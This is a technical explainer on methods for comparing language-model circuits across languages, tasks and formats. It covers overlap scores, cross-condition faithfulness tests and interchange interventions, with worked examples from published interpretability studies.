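With eight features in each set and ρ = 0.3, the averages have a cosine of 0.77, although the sets have no features in common. A high cosine may therefore reflect something broad that all the features share. But the cosine can also be low. When Saadatinia and colleagues replaced the contrasting prompts for sycophancy with unrelated encyclopedia text, the cosine fell to 0.33 and steering no longer reduced the behaviour. With ordinary web text as the contrast for toxicity, the edge overlap was only 0.07, but the cosine was 0.60 and steering still worked, though less well.

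Directions can also differ even when the components match. In the judge study, adding a direction taken from grammar ratings at the shared components raised Qwen2.5-7B's average entailment rating from 2.75 to 4.94 out of 5. Random vectors of the same length lowered ratings in Gemma-3-12B, so the effect depends on the direction. But a direction taken from yes-or-no similarity questions raised the average rating on the same similarity task by about 0.4 in Llama-3.1-8B. In the other four models, the average did not rise by more than 0.1, and in Qwen2.5-7B it fell from 2.86 to 2.08.

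The two formats share part of their circuits when compared by components, but little when compared by directions. The paper attributes the failed transfer of directions between formats to format-specific components near the output that cannot use the added signal. Another possible explanation is that the shared components represent the judgement differently in the two formats. Adding a direction from one format to the other does not distinguish between these explanations.

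### Choosing the unit from the claim

The main unit of analysis should be the one someone would act on if the claim were true. It should be heads for a claim about which heads to disable, and directions for a claim that a steering vector will transfer. A claim that information takes the same route requires edges, preferably with token positions. A claim that the model has a single concept of plural for both languages requires features or a subspace, and the dictionary should be trained on both languages.

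Researchers should then report overlap for at least one coarser and one finer unit, each with its own floor and ceiling. For a claim about heads, the coarser unit could be layers and the finer unit could be the directions that the heads write. For edges, these could be components and the signals sent along the edges. For features, they could be the components that write the features and the directions within the subspace the features span. Researchers should fix the cut-offs for each unit before seeing the overlap, or they could keep changing the unit until they got the answer they expected.

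If the coarser unit matches but the finer one does not, the first step is to check the finer unit's ceiling. If that ceiling is high, the languages probably use the same parts in different ways. If the finer unit matches but the coarser one does not, different parts may be doing the same job, as in the second toy model, where two heads write number to the same coordinate.

Suppose the circuits for English and Spanish agreement have a head IoU of 0.80 (ceiling 0.85), an edge IoU of 0.30 (ceiling 0.35), and a cosine of 0.20 between their number directions (ceiling 0.95). The edge score is low almost entirely because of noise, while the low cosine reflects a real difference. The model therefore uses nearly the same heads for both languages but represents number along different directions in them.

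## Running one condition's circuit on the other condition

An overlap score compares two lists of parts, but it can't show whether the parts that handle agreement in English are enough to handle it in Spanish. To test this, a researcher runs the English circuit on Spanish prompts and compares the result with that of the Spanish circuit. The ratio between the two results is called cross-condition faithfulness.

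### The test and its controls

From English to Spanish, the test has four steps:

1. Find a circuit in each language, and set aside some Spanish prompts that the search does not use.
2. Run the English circuit on those Spanish prompts, with every edge outside it corrupted, and calculate its faithfulness.
3. Test the Spanish circuit on the same prompts, and divide the English circuit's faithfulness by the Spanish circuit's.
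4. Repeat in the other direction.

If the circuits specify token positions, the researcher first has to translate them from one language to the other by role.

Both faithfulness scores have the same denominator, so it cancels:

cross-condition faithfulness (A on B) = faithfulness of A's circuit on B / faithfulness of B's circuit on B = (*m*ᴬ − *b*′) / (*m*ᴮ − *b*′)

Here *m*ᴬ and *m*ᴮ are the two circuits' scores on condition B, and *b*′ is the full model's score on B's corrupted prompts. Suppose the full model's logit difference in Spanish is +3 on clean prompts and −2 on corrupted ones. The Spanish circuit scores +2.25 (faithfulness 0.85), and the English circuit scores +1 (faithfulness 0.60). The English circuit's cross-condition faithfulness is then 3/4.25 = 0.71.

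The Spanish circuit has an advantage on the prompts used to select its edges, so it needs to be tested on separate prompts. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) note in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* that earlier studies tested circuits on the same examples used to find them. They split their own data to avoid this.

The ratio can also be high when the circuits are poor. If the Spanish circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.40 and the English one has 0.38, the ratio is 0.95, but neither circuit accounts for most of the behaviour. Automatic searches can produce poor circuits. Makou and colleagues found that in Pythia models above 160 million parameters, EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, at sizes where circuits from the slower ACDC method recovered 79% to 99%. Researchers should report both faithfulness scores along with the ratio.

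The result needs the same baselines as an overlap score: a random circuit with the same number of edges, which is easy to beat, and a circuit of the same size for an unrelated task. The English agreement circuit's faithfulness of 0.60 on Spanish agreement is good evidence that it contains something specific to agreement if the English name-completion circuit reaches only 0.05 on the same task, but only weak evidence if the name-completion circuit reaches 0.50.

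The test should keep only the edges that the search selected. A common shortcut keeps every outgoing edge of any node that has at least one outgoing edge in the circuit. Makou and colleagues found that this inflated circuit accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. With the shortcut, two circuits that share most of their nodes will probably each pass the test on the other's condition, even if their edges differ.

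### Nine tasks in GPT-2 small

In the best-known comparison of overlap and transfer, Hanna and colleagues began with six tasks in GPT-2 small: name completion, subject-verb agreement, predicting a later year, choosing a gender-stereotyped pronoun for a profession, naming the country of a capital, and naming the category of a thing (hypernymy). For each task, they took the smallest circuit they had found with a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

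These circuits might not have worked on any task but their own, in which case the experiment couldn't have shown whether overlap predicts transfer. The researchers therefore added three tasks they expected to resemble the existing ones. Two were variants of the later-year task, one with prices ("The ring's price ranges from $1741 to $17") and one with a rising sequence of numbers. The third reversed the capital task, with prompts like "Albania, whose capital". They ran every circuit on every task and divided each score by the score of that task's own circuit.

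| Circuits compared | Node IoU | Edge IoU | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and number-sequence variants | 0.64 | about 0.4 | high in both directions |
| Capital to country, and the reverse | high | about 0.4 | high in both directions |
| Hypernymy and capital to country | 0.58 | lower | 0.61 for the hypernymy circuit on capitals, 0.20 for the reverse |
| Most other pairs | at least about 0.25 | often 0.05 to 0.15 | near zero |

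Cross-task faithfulness had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 with node overlap and 0.83 with edge overlap. Node overlap alone explained 74% of the variance, and adding edge overlap did not improve on this.

Much of the strength of these correlations probably comes from the extremes. Unrelated circuits overlap little and fail on each other's tasks, while circuits for near-identical tasks overlap a lot and succeed. Overlap predicted transfer poorly for pairs between these extremes. IoU is the same in both directions, so a prediction based on it must give the hypernymy and capital circuits the same score on each other's tasks. The best single prediction, 0.405, is off by about 0.2 in each direction. The price and number-sequence circuits had a node IoU similar to that pair's but transferred well both ways.

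Hanna and colleagues also tried recall, which can differ depending on which of the two circuits is the reference. It correctly showed that the hypernymy circuit covers many of the other circuits, but it overestimated the similarity between hypernymy and the later-year tasks. A circuit can contain many of another circuit's edges and still be unable to do that circuit's task.

### Circuit size and missing edges

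The asymmetry is most likely due to circuit size, because the large hypernymy circuit was also moderately faithful on agreement and gendered pronouns, tasks that have little obvious connection to categories. In the extreme case, a circuit that contains the whole model is perfectly faithful on every task.

The same asymmetry can also arise when one condition needs everything the other needs and something more. Suppose a 500-edge Spanish circuit scores 0.90 on English, while a 200-edge English circuit scores 0.45 on Spanish. Running a 500-edge circuit for an unrelated task on English agreement would help to separate this explanation from the effect of circuit size. If the unrelated circuit also scores about 0.90, the Spanish circuit probably transfers because it is large. If the unrelated circuit scores near zero, the Spanish circuit probably contains most of what English agreement needs.

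A circuit can also fail because it lacks a single edge. The clearest evidence comes from circuits for the same task. For name completion, an EAP circuit had at least 90% of the hand-built circuit's nodes but zero faithfulness. The equivalent circuit for the later-year task had a faithfulness of only 0.51.

Two circuits can share almost all their edges and still differ greatly in faithfulness, because a node contributes nothing if the relevant information never reaches it. Suppose the number signal in a 200-edge circuit has to pass from the token embeddings to the first MLP, then to an attention head, and then to the logits. A second circuit with 199 of these edges has a recall of 99.5%, but if the missing edge is the one into the first MLP, its faithfulness is zero. If the signal were instead split evenly over ten parallel routes, losing one edge would remove only a tenth of it.

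Something similar seems to have happened with agreement, where EAP underrated the same edge. At about 250 edges, EAP's circuit overlapped more than EAP-IG's with the circuit from true patching scores, but EAP's faithfulness was poor while EAP-IG's was good.

When an English circuit fails on Spanish, a researcher can learn more by adding the Spanish circuit's other edges to it one at a time, starting with the strongest. If one edge raises faithfulness from 0.05 to 0.80, the two circuits are much more alike than the original failure suggested. The researcher can then patch that edge directly on English prompts to check whether the English search missed it.

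### High overlap without the deciding heads

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* gives an example where a transfer test would probably fail despite very high overlap. It compares name completion in GPT-2 Medium with a task about coloured objects. The prompt for the second task gives one solved example, then lists, say, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the pencil's colour.

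The paper finds each circuit by path patching, in which a change to one head's output can reach only chosen later components. It starts with the heads that affect the logits directly and works backwards to the heads that affect those. The two circuits share 25 heads. Four more heads are only in the name circuit and three are only in the colour circuit, so the reported overlap of 78% is intersection over union (25/32). Random sets of 29 and 28 heads from the model's 384 would share about two. Not all tasks overlap this much, since only three of the 18 components in the later-year circuit are also in the name circuit.

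The three heads missing from the name circuit carry information about which object the question refers to. Blocking their attention to the question reduced accuracy on colours from 49.6% to 35%, close to a random choice among three colours. Blocking random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%. If the name circuit were run on the colour task, these three heads would be outside it and would carry information from the corrupted prompt, which concerns a different object. The model would then probably choose the wrong colour, but the paper did not run this test.

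A second experiment suggests that the shared heads work the same way on both tasks. The name circuit has three inhibition heads, which steer the copying heads away from the repeated name, and a negative mover head, which lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. On colour prompts, the inhibition heads are active but spread their attention over all the colours. Forcing these four heads to attend to the two wrong colours raised accuracy to 93.7% with no new mistakes. Forcing only the inhibition heads to do so raised it to 81.5%.

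The experimenters needed to know the right answer to decide where the heads should attend, so the accuracy alone is not very surprising. The effect on the copying heads is more informative. They attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit, which is good evidence that they respond to the inhibition signal in both tasks.

### Running only the shared edges

A large circuit could pass in two conditions by containing a separate route for each. Running only the edges that both circuits share is a stricter test, because it removes any route found in only one of them.

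Bhaskar and colleagues did this in CodeLlama-13B with two kinds of prompt. The model had to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)", given either an instruction or three worked examples. Their search method, edge pruning, gives every edge a weight between 0 (corrupted activation) and 1 (clean activation). It trains all the weights together to preserve the model's predictions with as few edges as possible, then rounds each weight to 0 or 1.

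| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Found with instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Found with worked examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Shared edges only | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

The circuits have an IoU of 0.35, and the shared edges make up 63% of the smaller circuit. Random circuits of these sizes would share less than one edge on average.

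Dividing the accuracies gives a transfer of 0.96 from worked examples to the instruction and 0.85 in the other direction. These ratios overstate transfer, because guessing would be right about half the time if True and False are equally common. If we count only accuracy above 50%, the ratios fall to 0.88 and 0.66. The larger circuit transfers better here too.

By the same calculation, the shared edges retain 77% of the instruction circuit's performance but only 49% of the worked-example circuit's. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that a shared mechanism explains much of the performance in both settings and that the rest requires additional components. This seems right, but the number of additional components is uncertain. When they repeated the search in GPT-2 small from 12 random starting points, circuits for the same data had IoUs of about 0.5 to 0.7, so some of the edges that differ between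 the CodeLlama circuits may come from the search. Each CodeLlama search took about 35 hours on 32 GPUs, so measuring a repeatability ceiling would take a lot of compute. The study does not report one, nor does it test a circuit from an unrelated task.

### Exchanging one part of a circuit

A single score for the whole circuit can't show where two conditions diverge. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Same Task, Different Circuits* by exchanging one part of a circuit at a time. They compared text and images in three vision-language models (Qwen2-7B-VL, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B) on five tasks: counting objects, arithmetic, spatial order, factual recall and sentiment. For counting, the model received a list of words or a picture of the same objects, followed by a question such as how many bananas there were.

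Their circuits consisted of attention heads and individual MLP neurons at specific positions. For each task and format, they took the smallest circuit with faithfulness above 0.80 and divided it into three parts: the data (the list or picture), the query, and the last token, where the model generates its answer. They then measured the overlap of each part and rescaled it so that 0 is the overlap of random circuits of the same sizes and 1 is a perfect match.

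They then replaced, for example, the query part of the text circuit with the query part of the image circuit and tested the result on text. They did the same in the other direction and averaged the two scores. A score of 0 means that the replacement did no better than the same number of random components, and 1 means that faithfulness did not fall.

| Part of the circuit | Average rescaled IoU | Faithfulness after the exchange |
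|---|---|---|
| Data | about 0 | falls to the random level |
| Query | 0.12 | stays high |
| Last token | 0.38 | stays high |

The exchange shows that either set of query components is sufficient for both formats, although overlap alone would suggest that the models handle the query differently in each. Nikankin and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle found a similar mismatch between tasks. Their circuits for grammatical tasks did not overlap especially much with one another, but they performed other grammatical tasks better than they performed tasks such as reasoning.

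The data result is harder to interpret. The words in a list don't correspond to individual image patches, so Nikankin and colleagues ignored positions within the data and treated each transplanted component as active throughout it. This should have made transfer easier, so the failure is convincing. They conclude that the two data parts have completely different functions, but the test can't establish this. The exchange would also fail if different components performed the same function for words and for image patches, as the two heads do for English and Spanish in the second toy model.

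Averaging the two directions also hides any asymmetry between them. The image circuits contained 15% of the model's components on average and the text circuits 7%, so the image parts may have transferred better because they were larger.

Another experiment supports the claim that the data positions matter. Image representations became more similar to the corresponding text in later layers, apparently too late for the query to use them fully. Copying the later representations back into earlier layers raised accuracy on images by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about a third of the gap with text. The same procedure usually helped less on text prompts, so the extra processing alone probably does not explain the gain.

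### Transfer without the same computation

A circuit can be sufficient in two conditions and still compute different things in each. The first toy model has perfect cross-condition faithfulness in both directions, although its shared head encodes number differently in each language.

A circuit's success in a new condition also doesn't confirm the researcher's explanation of how it works. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability (2024)* tested the hand-built name-completion circuit on two kinds of prompt that its published algorithm should not be able to solve. The circuit still favoured the right name by a wide margin, and most of its heads behaved almost as they do on ordinary prompts. The algorithm evidently doesn't fully describe how the circuit works.

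The circuit also did much better than the full model, whose performance fell on the new prompts. If the full model's logit difference drops to 1 while the circuit's stays at 3, and the corrupted score is 0, the circuit's faithfulness is 3. The circuit evidently omits whatever lowers the model's performance in the new condition, so a score this far above 1 should count as a failure.

Corrupting a circuit's edges one at a time in each condition can show whether a circuit that transfers computes differently in the two. If corrupting an edge lowers the logit difference by 2 in English but has no effect in Spanish, the circuit works differently in the two languages, even if its total faithfulness is 0.90 in each. If the effects match, the model probably relies on the same edges in both languages, but the signals those edges carry could still differ.

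## Swapping activations between conditions

A circuit can pass every test described so far in both English and Spanish even if its components encode grammatical number differently in the two languages. To test whether the signals are interchangeable, a researcher needs to predict the answer a swap should produce, then copy activations from an English run into a Spanish one. This swap is called an interchange intervention.

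### Predicting the answer

The method belongs to causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm accurately describes a complicated system such as a neural network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) credits the method to earlier work by Geiger and colleagues. The researcher writes down an algorithm with at least one intermediate variable and proposes a place in the network that holds this variable. They then run the algorithm on one input, the receiving input, but set the variable to the value it would have on another input, the source. They make the same swap in the network by running it on the receiving input and replacing the activations at the proposed place with those from the source. If the proposal is right, the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

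*Causal Abstraction* illustrates the method with a task about two pairs of shapes. The answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results, so it has two intermediate variables.

| Input | First pair matches | Second pair matches | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving: triangle, triangle; triangle, square | yes | no | False |
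| Source: triangle, square; square, square | no | yes | False |
| Receiving, with the first result taken from the source | no | no | True |

Both inputs give False, but the swap should give True. A network that copied the source's answer would still give False, so an output of True is good evidence that the swapped activation holds the result of the first comparison.

Correct behaviour on ordinary inputs does not show that a proposed match between a network's neurons and an algorithm's variables is right. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a small network that gets every input right but fails some of the swaps under one such match.

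For agreement, the intermediate variable is the subject's number. The algorithm reads it from the noun, then selects the verb form with that number in the prompt's language. For example, the source prompt could be "Now the bakers here" and the receiving prompt "Ahora el panadero aquí". The English run gives "are" and the Spanish run gives "está". If both languages use the same number variable, the swap should give "están", which neither run gives without the swap.

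The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy:

interchange intervention accuracy = swaps that give the predicted answer / all swaps

### Setting up the swap

A swap between languages has seven steps:

1. State the intermediate variable and how it determines the answer.
2. Pair source and receiving prompts that have different values of the variable, and confirm that the model answers both correctly.
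3. Write down the predicted answer in the receiving language.
4. Match the token positions by role.
5. Choose what to swap, such as the whole residual stream at the subject, one head's output, or a single direction.
6. Run the swap at every layer. Choose the best layer on one set of pairs and report the score on another.
7. Record whether the model gives the predicted answer, the original answer, the source-language word or something else.

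The second step matters because a swap between two plural prompts should produce "están", which the model would have output anyway. If half the pairs match in grammatical number and half differ, a swap that does nothing scores 50%. *Causal Abstraction* points out that when the source and receiving prompts are identical, interchange intervention accuracy is just ordinary accuracy. Identical pairs are therefore useful for checking the code, but they provide no evidence about the mechanism.

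The pairs should also run in both directions, plural into singular and singular into plural. If the model tends to output "están" whenever something disturbs the subject, plural sources will seem to work and singular ones will fail.

Swapping the whole residual stream moves everything in the vector, including any information about language. In the earlier example with number in the first coordinate and language in the second, the English plural is (1, 1) and the Spanish singular is (−1, −1). A full swap puts (1, 1) into the Spanish run, and the model may well answer "are". To swap only the number, the researcher can replace the activation with

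**x**(new) = **x**(receiving) + [(**x**(source) − **x**(receiving)) · **d**] **d**

where **d** is the number direction, with length 1. Here **d** = (1, 0), and the result is (1, −1), a Spanish plural. *Causal Abstraction* gives the general version, in which the researcher changes coordinates, swaps some of the new ones and changes back. In a real model the researcher has to find **d** first, so the test pairs must be separate from those used to find it.

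The effect of a swap also depends on the layer. At the subject position, a swap should stop working once attention has copied the number to later tokens. A swap at the last position in the final layer always works, but trivially, because it replaces the receiving run's output with the source's.

### Scoring and controls

The share of swaps that give "están" means little without a ceiling and a floor. For the ceiling, the researcher swaps between two Spanish prompts. If these swaps often fail, the site or layer is wrong, and swaps from English could not have been expected to do better. For the floor, the researcher uses a source that has nothing to do with number, such as an English adverb from a sentence without a plural noun. These results are invented, and the receiving prompts are all Spanish singulars:

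| Answer after the swap | Spanish plural source | English plural source | Unrelated source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "están" (predicted) | 90% | 72% | 4% |
| "está" (unchanged) | 8% | 15% | 91% |
| "are" (source-language word) | 0% | 9% | 1% |
| Anything else | 2% | 4% | 4% |

The rescaled transfer is then

rescaled transfer = (English − unrelated) / (Spanish − unrelated) = (72 − 4) / (90 − 4) = 0.79

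English sources have 79% of the effect of Spanish sources. With 100 pairs, the 72% has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the rescaled score could be anywhere from 0.69 to 0.89 even if the ceiling and floor were exact. If the unrelated source erased the grammatical number and left the model to pick at random between two verb forms, the floor would be about 50%, and the same 72% would give a rescaled score of only 0.55.

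The "are" row is included because a swap can carry a finished word instead of grammatical number. Suppose English sources gave "están" 12% of the time and "are" 70% of the time. Counting any plural verb as a success would give 82% and a rescaled transfer of 0.91. Counting only "están" gives 0.09. The second score is the right one for a claim about shared number, because "are" shows that the swap carried over the English verb itself and the Spanish run did not use the number. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) also records how often a swapped fact comes out in the other language. Answers spelled the same in both languages, such as Paris in English and German, are best left out because they cannot show this difference.

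Another control separates language from content. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of text generation in several languages, compares activations from a matched source with those from a shuffled source (a different item in the same source condition) and with an average over all items. It scores the output language separately from the quality of the answer. If a shuffled source changes the output language as often as a matched one, the activation's effect on language doesn't depend on the particular sentence.

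The success rate of a swap is nearly impossible to interpret without these controls, and even with all of them, a swap can succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to the proposed variable.

### Swapping words between translation prompts

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) give the clearest demonstration that what a swap transfers depends on where it is made, in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. They gave Llama 2 7B prompts with five example translations followed by a word to translate. In one experiment, the source prompt contained a German word to translate into Italian, and the receiving prompt contained a French word with a different meaning to translate into Chinese. If the two words mean "book" and "lemon", there are four answers to track, the Italian and Chinese words for each concept.

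Dumas and colleagues built the set of acceptable answers from a multilingual dictionary, so that "magasin" and "boutique" both counted for "shop" in French. They added up the probabilities of these words' first tokens and made sure no two answer sets shared a token.

They first swapped the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, one layer at a time, over 200 pairs of prompts:

| Layer of the swap | Most likely answer |
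|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

The swap never produced "book" in Chinese. In the middle layers it changed the language but not the concept, and in later layers it changed both. A researcher who checked only for "book" in any language would have counted the later layers as a success, although the model may just have been finishing the Italian translation.

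The second experiment moved the swap to the last token of the word being translated. This matches positions by role, so it works even if the German and French words have different numbers of tokens. Dumas and colleagues also replaced the activations in every layer from a chosen starting layer to the end, because the concept seemed to reach the last token of the prompt over several layers. The model gave the Chinese word for "book" with high probability as long as the swap started at a layer from 0 to 15. This is the predicted answer, and neither prompt produces it by itself.

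Replacing so many layers makes the swap more effective, but it also means that the receiving run does none of its own processing at that position after the starting layer. The result shows that the model can, at later tokens, retrieve a concept from a German word and express it in Chinese, but not that the layers at that word would have processed the concept correctly.

A successful swap could still depend on a mechanism specific to translating German into Chinese. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for one concept over five source prompts, with input words in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. If the languages share a representation of the concept, averaging should preserve it while partly canceling the language-specific parts. If each language has its own representation, the average should be an incoherent mixture. Using the average instead of a single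 source prompt raised the probability of the correct Chinese word. Averaging over different prompts with the same pair of languages did not, so the gain isn't just due to averaging out noise from the examples in the prompt.

The first toy model shows a weakness in this argument. Its English plural is (+1, 0) and its Spanish plural is (0, +1), so a swap from one language to the other fails. But their average, (0.5, 0.5), still makes the verb plural in both languages. An average can work without a shared code if it includes the receiving language. The average used here excluded French, the receiving prompt's input language, but included Chinese, its output language. The activation for the Chinese word for "book" may account for some of the increase. Leaving both languages out of the average would rule this out.

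The broader conclusion doesn't depend on the average, since the single German source had already worked. Dumas and colleagues also put averaged concepts into prompts that asked for definitions. For definitions in English and French, the average excluded the receiving language, and the model's definitions were about as good as, or better than, those it wrote when prompted normally. They found the same benefit from averaging in five other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B.

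The main experiments include no swap from an unrelated source. This is less of a problem here than for agreement, because disrupting the model is unlikely to produce the Chinese word for "book" by chance. The lack of swaps between prompts in the same pair of languages is a bigger limitation, because without that ceiling it's hard to say how much of the concept's effect survives the change of language. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) has since used a variant of the method to track shared concepts during training.

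### Correcting wrong answers with English activations

Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can you map it to English?*, swapped activations to study why a model answers a question correctly in English but incorrectly in another language. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions with parallel translations and selected those where only the English answer was correct. They then copied the English activation into the run in the other language, one layer at a time, and counted how often the correct letter became the most likely answer.

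Ravisankar and colleagues swapped activations only at the last two tokens. These tokens had the same role in every language because every multiple-choice prompt ended in the same way and used the same Latin letters for the options.

As a control, they also repeated each swap with an unrelated English question that had the same correct letter. An English activation might carry only the answer letter, such as B, in which case any English question with that answer would fix the error.

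On the reading comprehension questions in Italian, there were 148 failures to correct. These are the results at the second-to-last token in layer 14:

| Source | Failures corrected |
|---|---|
| The same question in English | 68.9% |
| An unrelated English question with the same letter | 27.7% |
| Difference | 41.2 points |

The questions had four options, so a patch that made the model choose at random would correct about 25% of the failures. The control is close to that, which suggests that the activation in layer 14 carries little information about the letter by itself. Most of the matching source's effect must come from something specific to the question. In other layers, the two sources often had nearly the same effect. At the last token in the final layer, the English activation corrected nearly all the failures, but only because it replaced the Italian output with the English one.

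Ravisankar and colleagues conclude that poor alignment with English in the middle layers is the main reason for these errors. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that activations from a correct English run are often sufficient to correct an Italian one. Activations from a correct Spanish run, or from a reworded Italian question that the model gets right, might work just as well. The reworded question would also provide the missing ceiling for the correction rate. If it also corrected 70% of the failures, English would have no special role.

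The use of letters as answers is another limitation. "B" is the same in both languages, so there is no source-language word to score, and the English answer, the predicted answer and the correct Italian answer are always the same letter. Shuffling the options in the English prompt would separate them. If the right answer were B in English and D in Italian, the Italian run should output B if the swap carries the letter and D if it carries the content of the answer. A high rate of D would be much stronger evidence for shared content than the present result.

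### Swapping between separately trained models

All the swaps so far took place inside one model that had learned its languages together. Goldfish is a family of small models that each learned a single language, with the same architecture but separate data, vocabularies and parameters. *Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?* reports moving activations from one of these models to another unchanged, with no learned projection. According to its abstract, the swaps steer predictions in directions that fit the source's meaning, most strongly in the early and intermediate layers.

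This would be surprising, because nothing in training requires coordinate 17 to mean the same thing in an English model as in a German one. Two models could represent the same facts with the same geometry but along different axes, and swapping raw activations between them would then scramble the information.

The best evidence on this point comes from Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, who studied Goldfish models with and without a projection. They ran parallel sentences through two models and looked for the rotation that best maps one set of activations onto the other:

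W = the orthogonal matrix that minimises ‖XW − Y‖²

Each row of X is the first model's activation for a sentence, and the same row of Y is the second model's activation for its translation. An orthogonal matrix can rotate or reflect these activations but not stretch them. In the final layer, the rotated activation was closest to the correct translation's activation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation.

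They then tested swaps with prompts about the capitals of 30 countries. They matched positions by role, using the last token of the country's name in both prompts, and replaced every layer from a starting layer onwards. In a preliminary test, they had swapped one layer at the last token of the prompt, which raised the probability of the source country's capital by only about 7%, even within a single model.

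Zhou and colleagues ran more controls than the other two studies. Besides the rotated activation, they tested an activation from the receiving model itself, an unrotated activation, and a random vector with the same mean and covariance as the source model's activations. From English into German, the success rates were 98% within the German model, 85% with the rotation and about 50% for random vectors. Across five receiving languages, the rates were 76% to 98% within the model and 66% to 85% with the rotation. Unrotated activations had success rates below 50%.

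That last result is evidence against the claim that raw swaps work, but not a direct refutation, because the two studies may have used different prompts, positions and measures. Until someone reports raw swaps that clearly beat random vectors, the rotated result is more credible.

Zhou and colleagues use a weaker definition of success than the other studies. They count a swap as a success if it raises the probability of the source country's capital at all, even from 0.1% to 0.2%. They write that the rotated swap flips the German model's prediction in 85% of cases, but this measure cannot show that the capital became the most likely answer. They rejected a more flexible kind of projection after a stricter measure showed that it raised the probability of both the source country's capital and the receiving country's. The main results for the rotation need to be checked with the stricter measure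 too.

They also chose the starting layer separately for each receiving language, to bring out the effect. With a fixed start at layer 2, the rate for capitals between English and German was 79.7% instead of 85%. They used this fixed start for seven kinds of fact, without fitting the rotation again:

| Fact | Pairs | Within the model | Rotated | Random | Rescaled transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
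| Country to capital | 870 | 97.6% | 79.7% | 48.5% | 0.64 |
| City to country | 870 | 96.2% | 74.7% | 43.3% | 0.59 |
| Country to continent | 398 | 87.9% | 53.3% | 5.3% | 0.58 |
| Landmark to city | 450 | 76.7% | 60.7% | 38.9% | 0.58 |
| Work to author | 132 | 54.5% | 47.0% | 17.4% | 0.80 |
| Work to composer | 56 | 75.0% | 78.6% | 64.3% | 1.34 |
| Invention to inventor | 56 | 55.4% | 69.6% | 39.3% | 1.88 |

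The success rate for continents was 53.3%, while random vectors succeeded only 5.3% of the time. Without that measured floor, 53.3% could be mistaken for chance, because the measure can only go up or down. After rescaling, the four relations with the most pairs all have a transfer of about 0.6. The last two scores are above 1 because there are few pairs and the ceiling is close to the floor, so they should carry little weight. Even the 870 pairs for capitals come from only 30 countries, which makes the published confidence intervals too narrow.

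The consistency is still impressive because Zhou and colleagues fitted the rotation to whole sentences, not to these facts. It suggests that models trained on different languages arrive at similar relations between concepts, but it doesn't show that they encode those concepts in the same way.

A rotation is reasonable between separate models because their axes are arbitrary, but between two languages in one model it would change the claim being tested. In the first toy model, a quarter turn maps the English signal (+1, 0) onto the Spanish signal (0, +1), so rotated swaps would succeed every time. Only an unrotated swap reveals that the MLP cannot use an English signal for a Spanish verb.

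## Interpreting swaps that fail or succeed for the wrong reason

A swap from English to Spanish can fail even if both languages encode number the same way, for instance because the patch overwrites the wrong token, and it can succeed even if they encode number differently. A few more tests can usually narrow down the cause, but published studies often omit them.

### A judgement that transfers in one model but not in another

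*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* identified a core of components shared by the rating and yes-or-no circuits, then tested whether the core's activations work in both formats. The receiving prompt asks a yes-or-no question about a poor text, and the model answers No. The source prompt asks the model to rate a good text, and the expected rating is above 4. The test copies the whole core's activations from the source run into the receiving run. If the core holds a judgement that both formats use, the answer should change to Yes. On MNLI, an entailment dataset with three labels, it should change to "entailment".

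These are some of the results:

| Model and task | Probability of the positive answer before the swap | After the swap | Verdicts flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, entailment | 3% | 88% | 99.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity | 2% | 86% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, response quality | 2% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reviews | 0.4% | 41% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, entailment | 10% | 13% | 4.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B, entailment | 8% | 8% | 0.7% |
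| Gemma-3-27B, similarity | 31% | 78% | 96.8% |

The overlap between the circuits, measured before the swaps, did not predict which swaps would work. On grammaticality, the rating and yes-or-no circuits share 77 components in both Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, which have roughly 800 components each. The swap flipped 100% of verdicts in Qwen (though with only 26 pairs) and 14.9% in Gemma. On entailment, the circuits share more components in Gemma (70) than in Qwen (55), but the swap flipped only 3.7% of verdicts in Gemma and 99.1% in Qwen.

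### Why the other swaps failed

According to the paper, the core computes the same judgement for both formats, but the format-specific components after it do not always use the transferred activations, and are least likely to when several labels compete. In Gemma-3-27B, the late components for entailment spread their support over three labels, while those for similarity concentrate it on one, which matches the results for these two tasks in that model. But the swap flipped only 5.1% of similarity verdicts in Qwen2.5-14B and no grammaticality verdicts in Gemma-3-27B, where only two labels compete, and it flipped nearly all the entailment verdicts in Qwen2.5-7B.

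The paper acknowledges that the shared components may instead carry format-specific content. It describes this as less likely because a direction taken from one task's ratings can raise the ratings on another task. However, these steering tests show only that tasks share a judgement direction when both use ratings, not that yes-or-no prompts use the same direction.

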